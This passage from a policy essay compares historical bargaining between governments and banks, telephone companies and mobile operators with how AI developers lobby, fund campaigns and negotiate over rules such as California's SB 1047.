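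Bowman told Congress on 1 December 2026 that she expected the Fed to approve the final rules by the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*). The Fed scheduled the vote for 10 December (Gayed). Barr estimated that the proposals and an earlier change to leverage rules would together reduce capital for the largest banks by close to 6 percent (American Banker, *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*). *Courting Crisis* (Kress et al. 2026) argues that the proposals would substantially weaken the rules for those banks. R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) welcomes the proposals.

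The banks got terms far closer to what they wanted than the regulators' first proposal. It is hard to say how much their campaign contributed, because the election, the threat of a lawsuit and the flaws in that proposal also helped them.

### Firms too important to fail or to shut out

A government that cannot let a firm fail may still be able to threaten it in other ways. Wells Fargo was far too important to fail in 2008, but it still accepted the government's terms because its business was in the United States. An AI company's bargaining power likewise depends on both its importance to a country and what it would lose by defying the government. An American developer with most of its staff, investors and computing power at home is in roughly Wells Fargo's position in Washington, but it is closer to HSBC's position in a small foreign market, where it has less to lose.

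An AI company's failure would spread differently from a bank's. Depositors can withdraw their money from a bank within days, and its losses pass quickly to the banks that lent to it. If an AI developer went bankrupt, a buyer could keep its models running and many customers could move to a rival. Lenders and data-centre builders might still press for a rescue, but a government would have more time to refuse. Shutting out a developer would do more harm where hospitals or the armed forces had built systems around its models and could not easily change supplier.

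Paulson's threat also relied on powers that bank regulators already had. They licensed the banks, had examiners inside them and could declare their capital inadequate. An AI regulator without such powers would first have to get them from legislators. Companies that disagree about much else might unite to oppose that, as the banks did over capital.

Woll's argument applies most directly to joint contributions. If a government asked AI companies to pay into a common fund for safety testing, each could wait for the others to contribute, and the public might end up paying. Companies would find it harder to avoid obligations if each had its own, with its own penalty.

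The charter evidence bears on proposals to let AI developers choose among competing private certifiers. A certifier funded by developers' fees would have the same reason to be lenient as the Office of Thrift Supervision had, particularly if one developer supplied a large part of its income. Assigning certifiers by rotation would weaken that incentive and let the government compare different certifiers' verdicts on the same company.

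## Case histories from telecommunications

The US government divided the telephone industry by breaking up a monopoly, whose parts then lobbied against each other. US banks, by contrast, divided over branching because some were large and others small.

### AT&T before and after the break-up

For most of the twentieth century, AT&T ran the US long-distance network, most local telephone service and the factories that made the equipment. It accepted regulated prices, and regulators protected it from competitors. Long-distance revenue helped keep local bills low, which gave state regulators a reason to defend the arrangement. They also relied heavily on AT&T's own figures for what its services cost, and had no second national network for comparison.

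In 1949 the Justice Department sued to make AT&T sell its manufacturing arm, Western Electric. The Defense Department, which depended on the company for military work, took AT&T's side. Under the 1956 settlement, AT&T kept Western Electric in exchange for licensing its existing patents, mostly without charge, and staying out of unregulated businesses such as computing.

By the time the Justice Department sued again in 1974, AT&T had rivals, including MCI, which had won permission in 1969 to carry private business calls between Chicago and St Louis. In 1976 AT&T backed a bill to protect its long-distance monopoly. More than a hundred members of Congress sponsored it, but it never passed. The Defense Department again argued against a break-up, but in September 1981 the judge refused to dismiss the case and wrote that the government's evidence showed violations of antitrust law. Waiting for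 the verdict had become a poor outside option for AT&T. In January 1982 it agreed to give up all its local telephone companies, which held most of its assets, and gained the right to enter computing.

The government got far better terms in 1982 than in 1956, although the military needed AT&T both times. Rivals helped by giving evidence against the company and showing that others could carry long-distance calls. But microwave transmission had also made a second network much cheaper to build, and an unelected judge was harder to lobby than Congress.

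From January 1984, seven regional companies, the "Baby Bells", ran most local service. Long-distance companies had to pay them to start and finish each call, so higher charges benefited the Baby Bells at the long-distance companies' expense. The settlement that broke up AT&T also barred the Baby Bells from long distance. They lobbied for a decade to lift the ban, while AT&T, MCI and Sprint lobbied to keep it. Before the break-up, AT&T's managers would have decided such questions among themselves. The episode fits the claim that competition raises lobbying over divisive rules, but federal lobbying reports in their present form began only after a 1995 law, so we lack comparable spending records from before and after 1984.

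### The price of a copper wire

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 gave both the Baby Bells and their prospective competitors part of what they wanted. A Baby Bell could sell long-distance service in its own region once it had opened its local network to competitors. Entrants, including the long-distance companies, could rent parts of that network at prices based on cost. The Act also loosened limits on cable prices and on the ownership of broadcasters. The House passed the final bill by 414 votes to 16 and the Senate by 91 to 5. The majorities may have been so large partly because most of the industries involved got something. When a bill is that broad, opposing lobbies can trade favours as well as compete for influence.

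The Act left state commissions to set the rents, so the fight over them moved to the states. The most important rent was for the local loop, the pair of copper wires between a customer and the telephone company's switching office. In January 2003, entrants paid $2.59 a month in Illinois, $7.70 in New York and $12.14 in Texas for a loop in the densest part of the state. *Does Private Money Buy Public Policy?* (de Figueiredo and Edwards 2005; journal version 2007) argues that differences in cost could hardly explain such a range, and tests whether campaign money explained some of it.

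De Figueiredo and Edwards collected data on more than 53,000 contributions, worth over $22 million, from telecommunications companies and their employees to candidates for state legislatures. Legislators do not set loop prices, but they control the budgets of the commissions that do and can call commissioners to hearings. For each state and two-year election cycle from 1997 to 2002, de Figueiredo and Edwards calculated the share of the money that came from entrants, which averaged about a third.

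They found no clear relationship between the entrants' share and the loop price when they compared states with one another, but they did find one when they compared each state with itself over time. The second comparison removes lasting differences between states, such as geography or an old friendship between a commission and its local telephone company. A rise of 10 percentage points in the entrants' share went with a price about 60 cents lower, or roughly 4 percent of the average. Contributions from the previous cycle made no detectable difference.

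Entrants might also have given more in states where they already expected a price cut and were preparing to enter. De Figueiredo and Edwards found that earlier prices did not predict later contributions, but this does not rule out giving in anticipation of a cut. They also predicted each share from whether it fell in the lowest, middle or highest third of the sample, and the result barely changed. This check is weak because the thirds come from the same contributions and would reflect the same expectations.

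The size of the effect is also suspicious. The $22 million is about $110,000 per state and cycle. Entrants giving a third of that could have raised their share by 10 points by giving roughly $19,000 more. If they rented 100,000 loops in the state, a cut of 60 cents per loop per month would have saved them $720,000 a year. If the extra money were that powerful, local companies could easily have matched it. More likely, contributions rose and fell with a much larger effort of lobbying, legal argument and expert testimony, which de Figueiredo and Edwards could not measure. They themselves expected contributions to track lobbying.

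By contrast, a Cato Institute brief based on work by Anthony Fowler and colleagues concludes that companies on average do not benefit when a candidate they supported with campaign money wins. Both results could be right, because a company may gain nothing from one legislator's victory but still gain from the balance of political pressure on a price that few voters follow.

Loop prices also give some evidence of regulators' bargaining power. In states where a Baby Bell had won approval to sell long distance, loops cost about $2.90 less than would otherwise be expected. Low loop prices made approval more likely, so a company had reason to accept them. The federal government could obtain this concession because only it could grant the approval the Baby Bells wanted. It had this leverage only with the first approval, because a company already selling long distance had less to gain from keeping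 its loop prices low.

The two sides eventually merged. In 2004 a federal appeals court struck down important parts of the network-sharing rules, and AT&T soon stopped seeking new household customers. SBC, one of the Baby Bells, bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name. Verizon, another descendant of the old monopoly, bought MCI a few weeks later. The local companies had absorbed their best-funded opponents, and state commissions lost the companies that had argued hardest for cheap loops.

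### When companies lobby the regulator together

The loop dispute set whole groups of companies against each other, but many questions before the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) affect an industry more evenly. The commission requires companies to report private contacts with its officials during most rule-making, which makes it possible to see who lobbied on what. De Figueiredo and Tiller (2000), in *The Structure and Conduct of Corporate Lobbying*, used these reports to study 823 business contacts on 101 issues, mostly from early 1998. (This de Figueiredo is John; the author of the study of loop prices is Rui.)

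A regulator and a telecommunications lawyer scored each issue from 1 to 5 on questions such as how far companies' interests coincided and how easily a company could benefit from others' lobbying. The scores were then compared with what companies did. Large companies made more use of trade associations when their interests coincided. They preferred to lobby alone when they would have had to reveal trade secrets, because the other members of an association are often competitors.

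Large companies also made fewer contacts where free riding was easier. A 1 percent higher free-riding score corresponded to about 2.2 percent fewer contacts, though the evidence is only moderately strong. Small companies showed no clear pattern, perhaps because many could afford to lobby only through an association, if at all.

These results support the mechanism behind the claim that competition lowers lobbying for shared-interest rules, but they do not test the claim, because the study compares issues rather than markets with different numbers of firms. The extent to which interests coincided had no clear independent effect on the number of contacts. The number of contacts is also a crude measure of lobbying. A visit by an association representing thirty companies counts the same as a visit by one company, though it may impress officials more.

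Companies made fewer lobbying contacts of any kind when lobbying would expose trade secrets or other sensitive information, so regulators may hear less from companies on the subjects those companies know best. Better protection for confidential evidence could help, although it would also stop rivals from checking that evidence.

### Thirteen bidders for five licences

In 2000 and 2001, European governments sold licences for third-generation (3G) mobile networks, the first designed for fast internet access. Prices differed substantially between countries, although the licences were similar. The figures below come from *How (Not) to Run Auctions* (Klemperer, 2001), whose author is an economist who helped design the British sale.

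| Country | Date | Bidders | Licences | Revenue per head |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | March–April 2000 | 13 | 5 | €650 |
| Netherlands | July 2000 | 6 | 5 | €170 |
| Germany | July–August 2000 | 7 | 4 to 6, depending on the bids | €615 |
| Switzerland | November–December 2000 | 4 | 4 | €20 |
| Denmark | September 2001 | 5 | 4 | €95 |

Britain, the Netherlands and Switzerland all used an ascending auction, in which bids rise until only as many bidders remain as there are licences. The price therefore depends on how much the strongest losing bidder is willing to pay. Suppose four companies would each pay €400 per head for one of four licences and a fifth would pay €350. The price stops at about €350. If the fifth company forms a partnership with one of the others, nobody is left to push the price up, and all four licences sell for the minimum set by the government. Competition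 requires more bidders than licences, however large the bidders are.

Britain had four mobile operators and sold five licences, so at least one had to go to a newcomer. Nine newcomers bid. The Netherlands copied the design but had five operators for its five licences. Newcomers expected that the established companies would probably outbid them, and the strongest newcomers, including Deutsche Telekom and Hutchison, partnered with Dutch operators instead. Versatel, a weak newcomer, was the only one to bid alone. It stopped after Telfort, a rival bidder, threatened in a letter to sue it for damages if it continued.

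The Dutch government took no action over the letter. Klemperer suggests that excluding Telfort would have ended the auction at once, and that a meaningful fine would have had to be hundreds of millions of euros. Having too few bidders thus lowered the price and made the rules difficult to enforce.

A week before Switzerland's spectrum auction, nine companies were interested in bidding, but the government allowed them to combine and only four bidders remained. The government postponed the sale and tried to change the rules, but the remaining bidders argued successfully that it had to keep the original ones. They paid little more than the minimum price, which the government had set extremely low. Britain had kept the right to cancel its own auction in such a case. A credible right to cancel would have been worth a great deal to the Swiss government, because it could have sold the spectrum later.

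Part of the gap in licence prices between countries reflects a market collapse. European telecommunications shares fell by more than a third between the British and Swiss auctions. Licence values probably fell further, because a licence is worth the network's expected earnings minus the cost of building it. If a network will earn 100 and cost 70 to build, the licence is worth 30, and a 10 percent fall in expected earnings cuts that by a third.

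But the falling market cannot explain most of the Dutch result, because Germany raised €615 per head only weeks later. It explains more of the Swiss result. Five days before the sale, Switzerland's telecommunications regulator still predicted about €400 per head. If that was right, the falling market accounts for €250 of the €630 gap with Britain, and the lack of competition for the other €380. On Klemperer's more cautious figure of €300, the market accounts for €350 and the lack of competition for €280.

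Klemperer had a professional interest in showing that auction design matters, but share prices support his claim. When the Swiss field shrank from five bidders to four, shares in Swisscom, the national operator, jumped. He cites a study estimating that investors then expected bidders to pay about €570 less per head. The margin of error is large, at €320 either way, but even the low end implies that losing one bidder cost Switzerland €250 per head.

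By September 2001 analysts valued licences at around €50 per head, and Denmark had four operators and four licences to sell. It asked for sealed bids and kept the number of bidders secret, so an existing operator could not wait to see whether a newcomer entered and then outbid it. A newcomer won a licence, displacing one of the four operators, and Denmark raised nearly twice what most analysts had expected. A government with few potential bidders can therefore regain some bargaining power by leaving them unsure how much competition they face.

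Hong Kong planned an auction like Denmark's, but its strong established operators lobbied successfully for a simple ascending auction instead. This improved their bargaining position before the auction began, and only four bidders came forward for the four licences. All the existing operators stood to gain from the weaker format, so none had reason to oppose it.

A good sale depends on more than high bids. In 2001 the Finnish company Sonera returned a Norwegian licence to the government without compensation because it no longer thought the network worth building. A company that has paid too much, or accepted conditions it cannot afford, may leave after the government has turned other applicants away.

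### Mobile competition and politicians on the board

Besides selling licences, governments shape mobile markets by deciding whether customers can keep their numbers when they switch operators, whether foreigners may own a network, and whether operators must share equipment. In *Political Determinants of Competition in the Mobile Telecommunication Industry*, Faccio and Zingales (2018) asked why some governments choose rules that favour competition and others do not.

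One study compared telecommunications rules with prices and market shares in 148 countries, allowing for income, population, population density and inflation. It scored the rules using a scorecard from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, after removing items that measured market outcomes. Where customers could keep their numbers when they switched operators, a monthly plan with one gigabyte of data cost about $10 less on average, and the two largest operators' combined market share was 4 percentage points smaller. In Israel, the score rose from 17.5 to 52 out of 88 between 2010 and 2012, while average revenue per user fell by a third.

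Operators often argue that low prices would leave them too little money to invest. Faccio and Zingales found no evidence that countries whose rules did more to promote competition had worse service or less investment. Democracies tended to have such rules.

One study measured political connections by searching the biographies of 6,121 executives, directors and other senior staff at 410 operators for people who had held high political office or worked for someone who had. Countries with more such people tended to have less competitive rules. A one-standard-deviation increase in connections was associated with a competitiveness score a quarter of a standard deviation lower.

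The raw figures are less striking. Connected people made up 5.35 percent of the total in the countries with the least competitive rules and 4.76 percent in those with the most. Poland had a share of 13 percent despite having one of the most competitive sets of rules. Causation could also run the other way, since a company under heavy regulation has more use for a former minister. Past state ownership of the telephone company may also have left behind both protective rules and many politicians on the board.

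The study's best-known estimate, that US customers would save $65 billion a year at German prices and $44 billion at Danish ones, is also its weakest. The calculation takes the difference in revenue per customer, subtracts an allowance for subsidised handsets, and multiplies the result by 233 million customers. It does not adjust for how much people used their phones or what the networks cost to build, although 23 percent of US connections used the faster 4G standard in 2013, against 3 percent in Germany. The estimate also depends on the exchange rate. The revenue figures are from late 2015, when the euro was worth about a sixth less in dollars than two years earlier. At the earlier rate, the German figure would fall to about $53 billion.

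Faccio and Zingales (2022) are more careful in the journal version, writing that competitive rules are "associated with" lower prices and dropping the American savings from the abstract. They also report that the link between connections and rules holds when they control for fixed differences between countries, which answers part of the objection about national history. The evidence that rules affect prices is still stronger than the evidence that politicians on boards affect rules.

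Faccio and Zingales found that governments in more competitive markets had raised more from licence auctions relative to the industry's revenue. A likely reason is that a market with few operators also has few bidders. A government might still be tempted to promise licence winners limited competition, because companies will pay more for a licence that comes with fewer rivals. In the merger model by Cowgill and colleagues, for example, a monopoly earns more than two rivals put together.

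### What a scarce licence adds to a government's leverage

A mobile company cannot legally run a network without a spectrum licence, which the government can withhold just as the FDA can withhold approval of a new drug. A company that refuses the government's terms therefore has nothing to sell in that country. Because a licence granted to one company is unavailable to the others, each bidder also has to worry about what its rivals will offer.

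A safety rule usually lacks that last feature. If five companies must all run the same test, none of them gains a place by offering to run a better one. They may all prefer a weaker test and lobby for it together. The British auctioneer could also do without the agreement of eight of the thirteen companies, but a safety regulator cannot.

A government can benefit from a licence through conditions as well as cash. The 3G licences required companies to build networks on a set schedule. If a licence is worth €400 per head to a company and a condition would cost it €100 per head, the company will pay up to €300 per head. As with product approvals, though, the government's leverage is greatest before the company has customers.

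Italy reserved the right to withdraw a spectrum licence from auction if too few bidders came. Klemperer criticised this rule because it would have left customers with a more concentrated market just to make the auction look competitive. A government that limited the number of AI developers to increase its leverage over them would face the same problem. Unlike the physical limit on spectrum, a cap on developers would be a barrier to entry created by policy, and established companies would welcome it.

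Some things AI companies need are already scarce or require permission. A connection to the electricity grid is the most like spectrum, because power promised to one data centre is not available to another. Officials could, for instance, connect companies sooner if they accept security inspections. However, a developer could build its own generators, or move its project to another state or country and still serve the same customers. The body that allocates connections is often a utility with a duty to treat customers alike, so it might need a new law before it could favour safer companies.

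Public contracts let a government choose among bidders and write safety conditions into the purchase. Developers that disagree about regulation still compete for the same contract, so the government can turn to another bidder if one rejects its terms. However, the conditions may cover only the version the government buys, and a company with enough private customers can decline to bid. The government has the most leverage over companies that need the revenue or want the reputation that comes with having it as a customer.

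A government can also get its way by withholding export permits for advanced chips, but these permits bind the chip maker or the foreign buyer more directly than a domestic model developer. They also need not be scarce, since approving one company's shipment does not prevent approval of another's. Exporters may therefore unite to ask for looser limits instead of bidding against each other, unless officials set a quota. A quota would divide them but also give each a reason to lobby for a larger share.

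## Records and interviews on lobbying by AI companies

AI companies' federal lobbying reports show how much the companies spend on lobbying but not which rules they lobby on, whereas the contact reports that telecommunications companies file with the FCC do identify the rules.

### Federal lobbying from 2023 to 2026

The table shows federal lobbying spending in millions of dollars. Most of the figures come from *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* and *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), two analyses by the political reform group Issue One.

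| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | 5.1 (third quarter only) | 24.3 | 26.3 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| Alphabet | 3.0 (Google, third quarter only) | 14.9 | 16.6 | 9.4 | – |
| Microsoft | 2.3 (third quarter only) | 10.3 | 10.1 | 5.6 | – |
| Nvidia | 0.60 | 0.64 | 4.95 | 2.55 | Just under 6 for these three together |
| OpenAI | 0.26 | 1.76 | 2.99 | 2.22 | |
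| Anthropic | 0.28 | 0.72 | Over 2.1 (nine months) | 3.53 | |

The quarterly figures for 2023 come from Axios (2023), and Meta's latest figure comes from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Some annual figures are approximate because they are calculated from percentage changes or running totals. Anthropic's first two are the least certain. They come from PowerMap (2026), a lobbying website that elsewhere lists Meta's 2025 total as its 2024 total. Issue One dates Anthropic's first lobbying to March 2024, which seems to rule out any spending in 2023. Both sources could be right if Anthropic used an outside firm before it had its own lobbyists.

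In 2024 Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about an eighth as much on lobbying as Meta. By the third quarter of 2026 they spent about as much as Meta. Meta's own spending had hardly changed from the $5.8 million that Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reported for the third quarter of 2025.

Issue One tracks 11 technology companies and trade associations, whose combined lobbying spending rose by 10 percent, or $3.7 million, between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Established companies already had large policy offices, so most of the increase came from newcomers OpenAI and Anthropic building theirs. This fits the idea that starting to lobby has a fixed cost, although in the merger model a merger makes that cost worth paying.

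### Why published totals disagree

Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, published in October 2026, puts third-quarter lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 23 percent more than in the second quarter and 61 percent more than a year earlier. An Albanian news report, 24 ore's *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), gives a lower total of nearly $6 million for the same three companies.

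The most likely reason is double counting. Suppose a company spends $600,000 on its own lobbyists and pays an outside firm $400,000. The company reports the full $1 million, and the outside firm reports the $400,000 as income. Adding the two reports gives $1.4 million.

The second-quarter figures support this explanation. The $7.5 million figure and the 23 percent increase imply about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the three companies' own reports add up to $4.42 million. The gap is about $1.7 million in the second quarter and $1.6 million in the third, which is consistent with fairly steady fees to outside firms. If that explains the gap, the spending in the companies' own reports rose by about a third between the two quarters, faster than the published 23 percent.

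An earlier figure for OpenAI seems to have the same problem. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reported that OpenAI spent more than $1.7 million on lobbying in the first half of 2025. But Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarises a *Financial Times* report, says OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million a year later. That implies it spent little more than $1.1 million in the first half of 2025.

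Google's totals differ for another reason. Fortune (2026) reports that its parent company, Alphabet, files through several subsidiaries. Issue One puts Alphabet's 2025 lobbying spending at $16.6 million, while *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* cites a Bloomberg figure of $13.1 million. Axios' quarterly figures for Google are consistent with the lower number, so Bloomberg probably left out the other subsidiaries.

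Some comparisons cover only fees to outside lobbyists. Bloomberg Government found that the American Society of Composers, Authors, and Publishers paid registered lobbyists more than Apple did in 2025. Apple reported spending $2.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of that year alone, so the comparison almost certainly omits spending on Apple's in-house staff.

### Growth, competition and threat

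*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Revenue had grown by about 47 percent since the second quarter, so second-quarter revenue was roughly $11.6 billion. Anthropic spent $1.97 million on lobbying in the second quarter, or about $170 per million dollars of revenue. In the third quarter of 2025, it had spent just over $1 million, or more than $700 per million dollars of revenue. Between those two quarters, its lobbying spending nearly doubled but fell by about 75 percent relative to revenue.

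Anthropic's growth alone could explain the increase in its lobbying. McCarty and Shahshahani found that a company's lobbying grows by about 0.7 percent when its revenue grows by 1 percent. Anthropic's revenue grew about 8.3-fold over those three quarters, so at that rate its lobbying would have grown more than fourfold (8.3^0.7). It actually grew just under twofold. However, the estimate comes from ordinary companies, and a company whose sales grow this fast may take longer to hire lobbyists than to win customers.

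There is also good evidence that regulation drove some of the lobbying. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted 1,332 federal lobbyists working on AI in 2022 and 3,570 in 2025, which raised their share of all federal lobbyists from 11 to 26 percent. Many did not work for AI companies. *AI Lobby Expands* reports that more than 550 organisations lobbied on AI in the first half of 2024, including insurers, universities and health care groups. An insurer has reason to lobby over possible new AI rules, but little reason to lobby because of rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic.

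The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* links Anthropic's rising lobbying budget to its disputes with officials. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both set records for lobbying spending in the second quarter of 2026, when Anthropic faced export controls and OpenAI faced government delays to a new model.

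Nvidia's record makes it slightly easier to separate the effect of threat from that of competition. Nvidia was already the dominant designer of AI chips in 2024, when it spent $640,000 on lobbying. In 2025, with its sales to China at stake, it spent nearly eight times as much, though its market position had changed far less. But its revenue was also growing quickly, and one company's history isn't enough to determine how much each cause contributed.

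The evidence that competition affects lobbying is the weakest. The main developers were already rivals in 2023, and no merger or break-up since then has changed their number suddenly enough to compare spending before and after. The spending totals also combine lobbying for rules that serve the companies' shared interests with lobbying over rules that divide them, so a rise in the total supports neither of the first two claims about competition.

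### Campaign money and the Bores race

Campaign spending has grown much larger than lobbying spending. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a campaign group that supports AI regulation (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). That is about 11 times what Anthropic spent on lobbying in the first half of 2026, and more than the $37 million that Project On Government Oversight counts for lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together since the start of 2024.

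The largest group on the other side is Leading the Future, a super PAC founded in August 2025 that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws. Its main backers are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The Brennan Center also lists Ron Conway, an investor who gives to Democrats, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir who has given to groups supporting Republicans. Andreessen Horowitz first registered to lobby in 2023, when it spent $120,000 in a quarter.

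Published totals for campaign money also measure different things. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) reports that more than $190 million had gone into technology companies' super PACs by April 2026. Campaign Legal Center's later figure of more than $180 million covers donations from AI developers and a few named executives and investors, so it could be lower even though donations continued. Both figures count money given, not money spent on elections. Earle reports that by September, Public First Action had kept most of its funds in reserve.

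The two sides fought most openly over Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who ran for Congress in Manhattan. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state safety law for frontier AI developers, and Leading the Future made him its first target. Public First Action gave $3 million to a PAC supporting him, part of a $10 million effort by groups linked to Anthropic. Bores lost the Democratic primary to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher.

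A single race can't show that Leading the Future's money decided the outcome. Lasher had other advantages, including his past work for the district's retiring congressman, Jerrold Nadler. Groups linked to Anthropic also spent heavily, so the two sides' spending may largely have cancelled out. Leading the Future can still present the result as a warning to other legislators, and its attack could have had an effect if it made legislators elsewhere more reluctant to sponsor AI bills.

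The November elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress, went better for supporters of regulation. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly and groups favouring safety rules had done well, but that the issue of AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. A national swing of that size would have carried many candidates to victory whoever funded them, and campaign groups often back candidates who are likely to win anyway. Neither Bores's defeat nor the November results show how much influence the money bought.

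People also disagree about what the donors want. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", though Anthropic's $40 million is an exception. Commenting on that money in Earle's article, James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, said that a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". The donation is equally consistent with sincere concern about safety.

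### What experts and documents add

Interviews are one way to study influence that leaves no financial record. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy about how companies influence it. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or shaping what officials see as the problem and which solutions they consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, which includes ordinary lobbying. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned companies' control of information. Seven described officials deferring to the industry's status, and seven described influence through the media.

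These experts were mainly worried that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others. Stigler, by contrast, expected industries to seek regulation that shields them from new competitors. Both could happen in AI, since a company might oppose most rules while supporting one that burdens its rivals.

The numbers show how many experts raised each channel, not how well it works. Agenda-setting may come up most often because policy experts see it most often, and 17 people are too few to settle which channel matters more. The interviews also took place before Leading the Future and Public First existed, so experts interviewed now would probably talk more about campaign money.

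Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies can use safety evaluations and alignment techniques to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. Useful safety work could therefore also serve a political purpose, but the paper does not measure how often it has led regulators to weaken a rule. A regulator may have good reason to adopt a test that a company invented, if outsiders can check that it works.

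Documents can reveal differences between what a company says in public and what it asks for in private. In *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Avoid Harsher AI Rules* (2023), *Time* published a paper that OpenAI had sent to EU officials in 2022. In it, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, though customers could put it to high-risk uses. When the article appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for AI regulation. A company can want some regulation and still object to a particular category, but his public statements alone would not have revealed OpenAI's objection.

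Written comments make it easier to compare companies because the companies are answering the same question at the same time. In March 2025 several developers sent the White House comments on its upcoming AI Action Plan. OpenAI and Google both asked for federal relief from differing state laws and for freedom to train models on copyrighted material. Anthropic focused on testing models for national security risks and on tighter controls on chip exports, while Google warned that export rules could burden American cloud companies. All three wanted more electricity for AI and wider use of AI in government.

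Public comments show only the positions that companies are willing to defend openly, and companies may put their effort into quite different issues. *Lobbying Report* (2026), Anthropic's disclosure for the second quarter, gives some idea of its priorities. It lists 25 matters under its main heading, including military procurement, online child safety and the effects of AI on jobs. Six entries mention export controls or distillation, which here means training a model on the outputs of a competitor's model. But the list does not show how much lobbying each matter received, because a single meeting and a three-month campaign would each appear as one entry.

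### Lobbying in Brussels

The EU's register shows a similar increase, though it covers the whole digital industry. In October 2025 LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, another group critical of corporate lobbying, put the industry's declared lobbying budgets at €151 million a year, about a third more than the €113 million they had counted in 2023. Meta's share was €10 million, less than half of what it spent on federal lobbying in the United States that year.

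The increase came as the EU was adopting and then reconsidering its AI rules, so the threat of regulation is again a simple explanation. But these companies also lobby on online advertising, competition law and content moderation, and the register does not break down their budgets by issue. The €151 million therefore includes spending on issues other than AI.

### One lobby or several

Whether AI companies act together depends mostly on the issue. The table describes the positions that the main US companies have taken since 2025.

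| Issue | Positions | Type of rule within the AI industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training on copyrighted work | Developers broadly agree, against music and publishing groups | Shared-interest |
| Electricity and data centres | Broad agreement | Shared-interest |
| Distillation by Chinese developers | OpenAI and Anthropic both object to it | Shared-interest for closed developers |
| Chip exports to China | Anthropic wants tighter limits, Nvidia looser ones | Divisive |
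| Blocking state AI laws | OpenAI and Google sought federal relief, and Anthropic opposed a ten-year ban on state laws | Divisive |
| Government contracts | Developers compete for them | Divisive |

AI developers' strongest opponents on copyright come from outside the industry. Bloomberg Government reports that the Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025. Legislators can therefore hear both sides even when every AI developer wants the same rule. No equally well-funded group has an obvious commercial interest in strict safety testing, so legislators depend more on disagreement among the developers to hear both sides of that issue.

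The companies have publicly attacked each other over chip exports. When Anthropic called for tighter controls in 2025 and described how smugglers were getting chips into China, Nvidia accused it of telling "tall tales". Their disagreement gives officials two informed accounts of the same trade, though officials may not side with the more accurate one. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* treats the White House's later decision to allow sales of advanced chips to China as a reward for the industry's lobbying, but that decision went against Anthropic's position.

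The companies' choice of lobbyists points to some cooperation. Issue One found that Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI together had 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026. Of these, 31 worked for outside firms that represented at least two of the six companies. A lobbyist can hardly argue both sides of the same bill, so these 31 probably work mainly on issues where their clients agree, or on different issues for each client.

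Trade associations seem to do much less of the lobbying for AI companies than for car dealers. In the same quarter, TechNet and NetChoice, two technology trade associations, spent a combined $500,000, compared with nearly $19 million for the six companies. Other associations also lobby on AI, so the associations' true share is higher, but this is still the pattern that Bombardini and Trebbi found in concentrated industries.

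A policymaker who wants a safety rule can therefore expect some companies to support the general idea, but they may still oppose its more burdensome details. Anthropic and OpenAI could disagree about whether a law should require testing and still both resist a test that delayed every new model by six months. That agreement would show up in the changes they requested as the bill was drafted, not in their budgets or donations.

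## Case histories of bargaining between governments and AI companies

California publishes every draft of its bills, so anyone can see which demands legislators dropped while AI developers lobbied them, though the drafts do not show why.

### From SB 1047 to the RAISE Act

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to guard against catastrophic harm, keep the ability to shut a model down, and answer to a new state agency. The attorney general could have sued a developer for careless safety practices before anyone was hurt.

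Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic offered in July to support it if legislators dropped the agency and most enforcement before harm occurred. In August, legislators dropped the agency, limited fines to cases of actual harm or imminent danger, and changed the standard from "reasonable assurance" of safety to "reasonable care". Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain.

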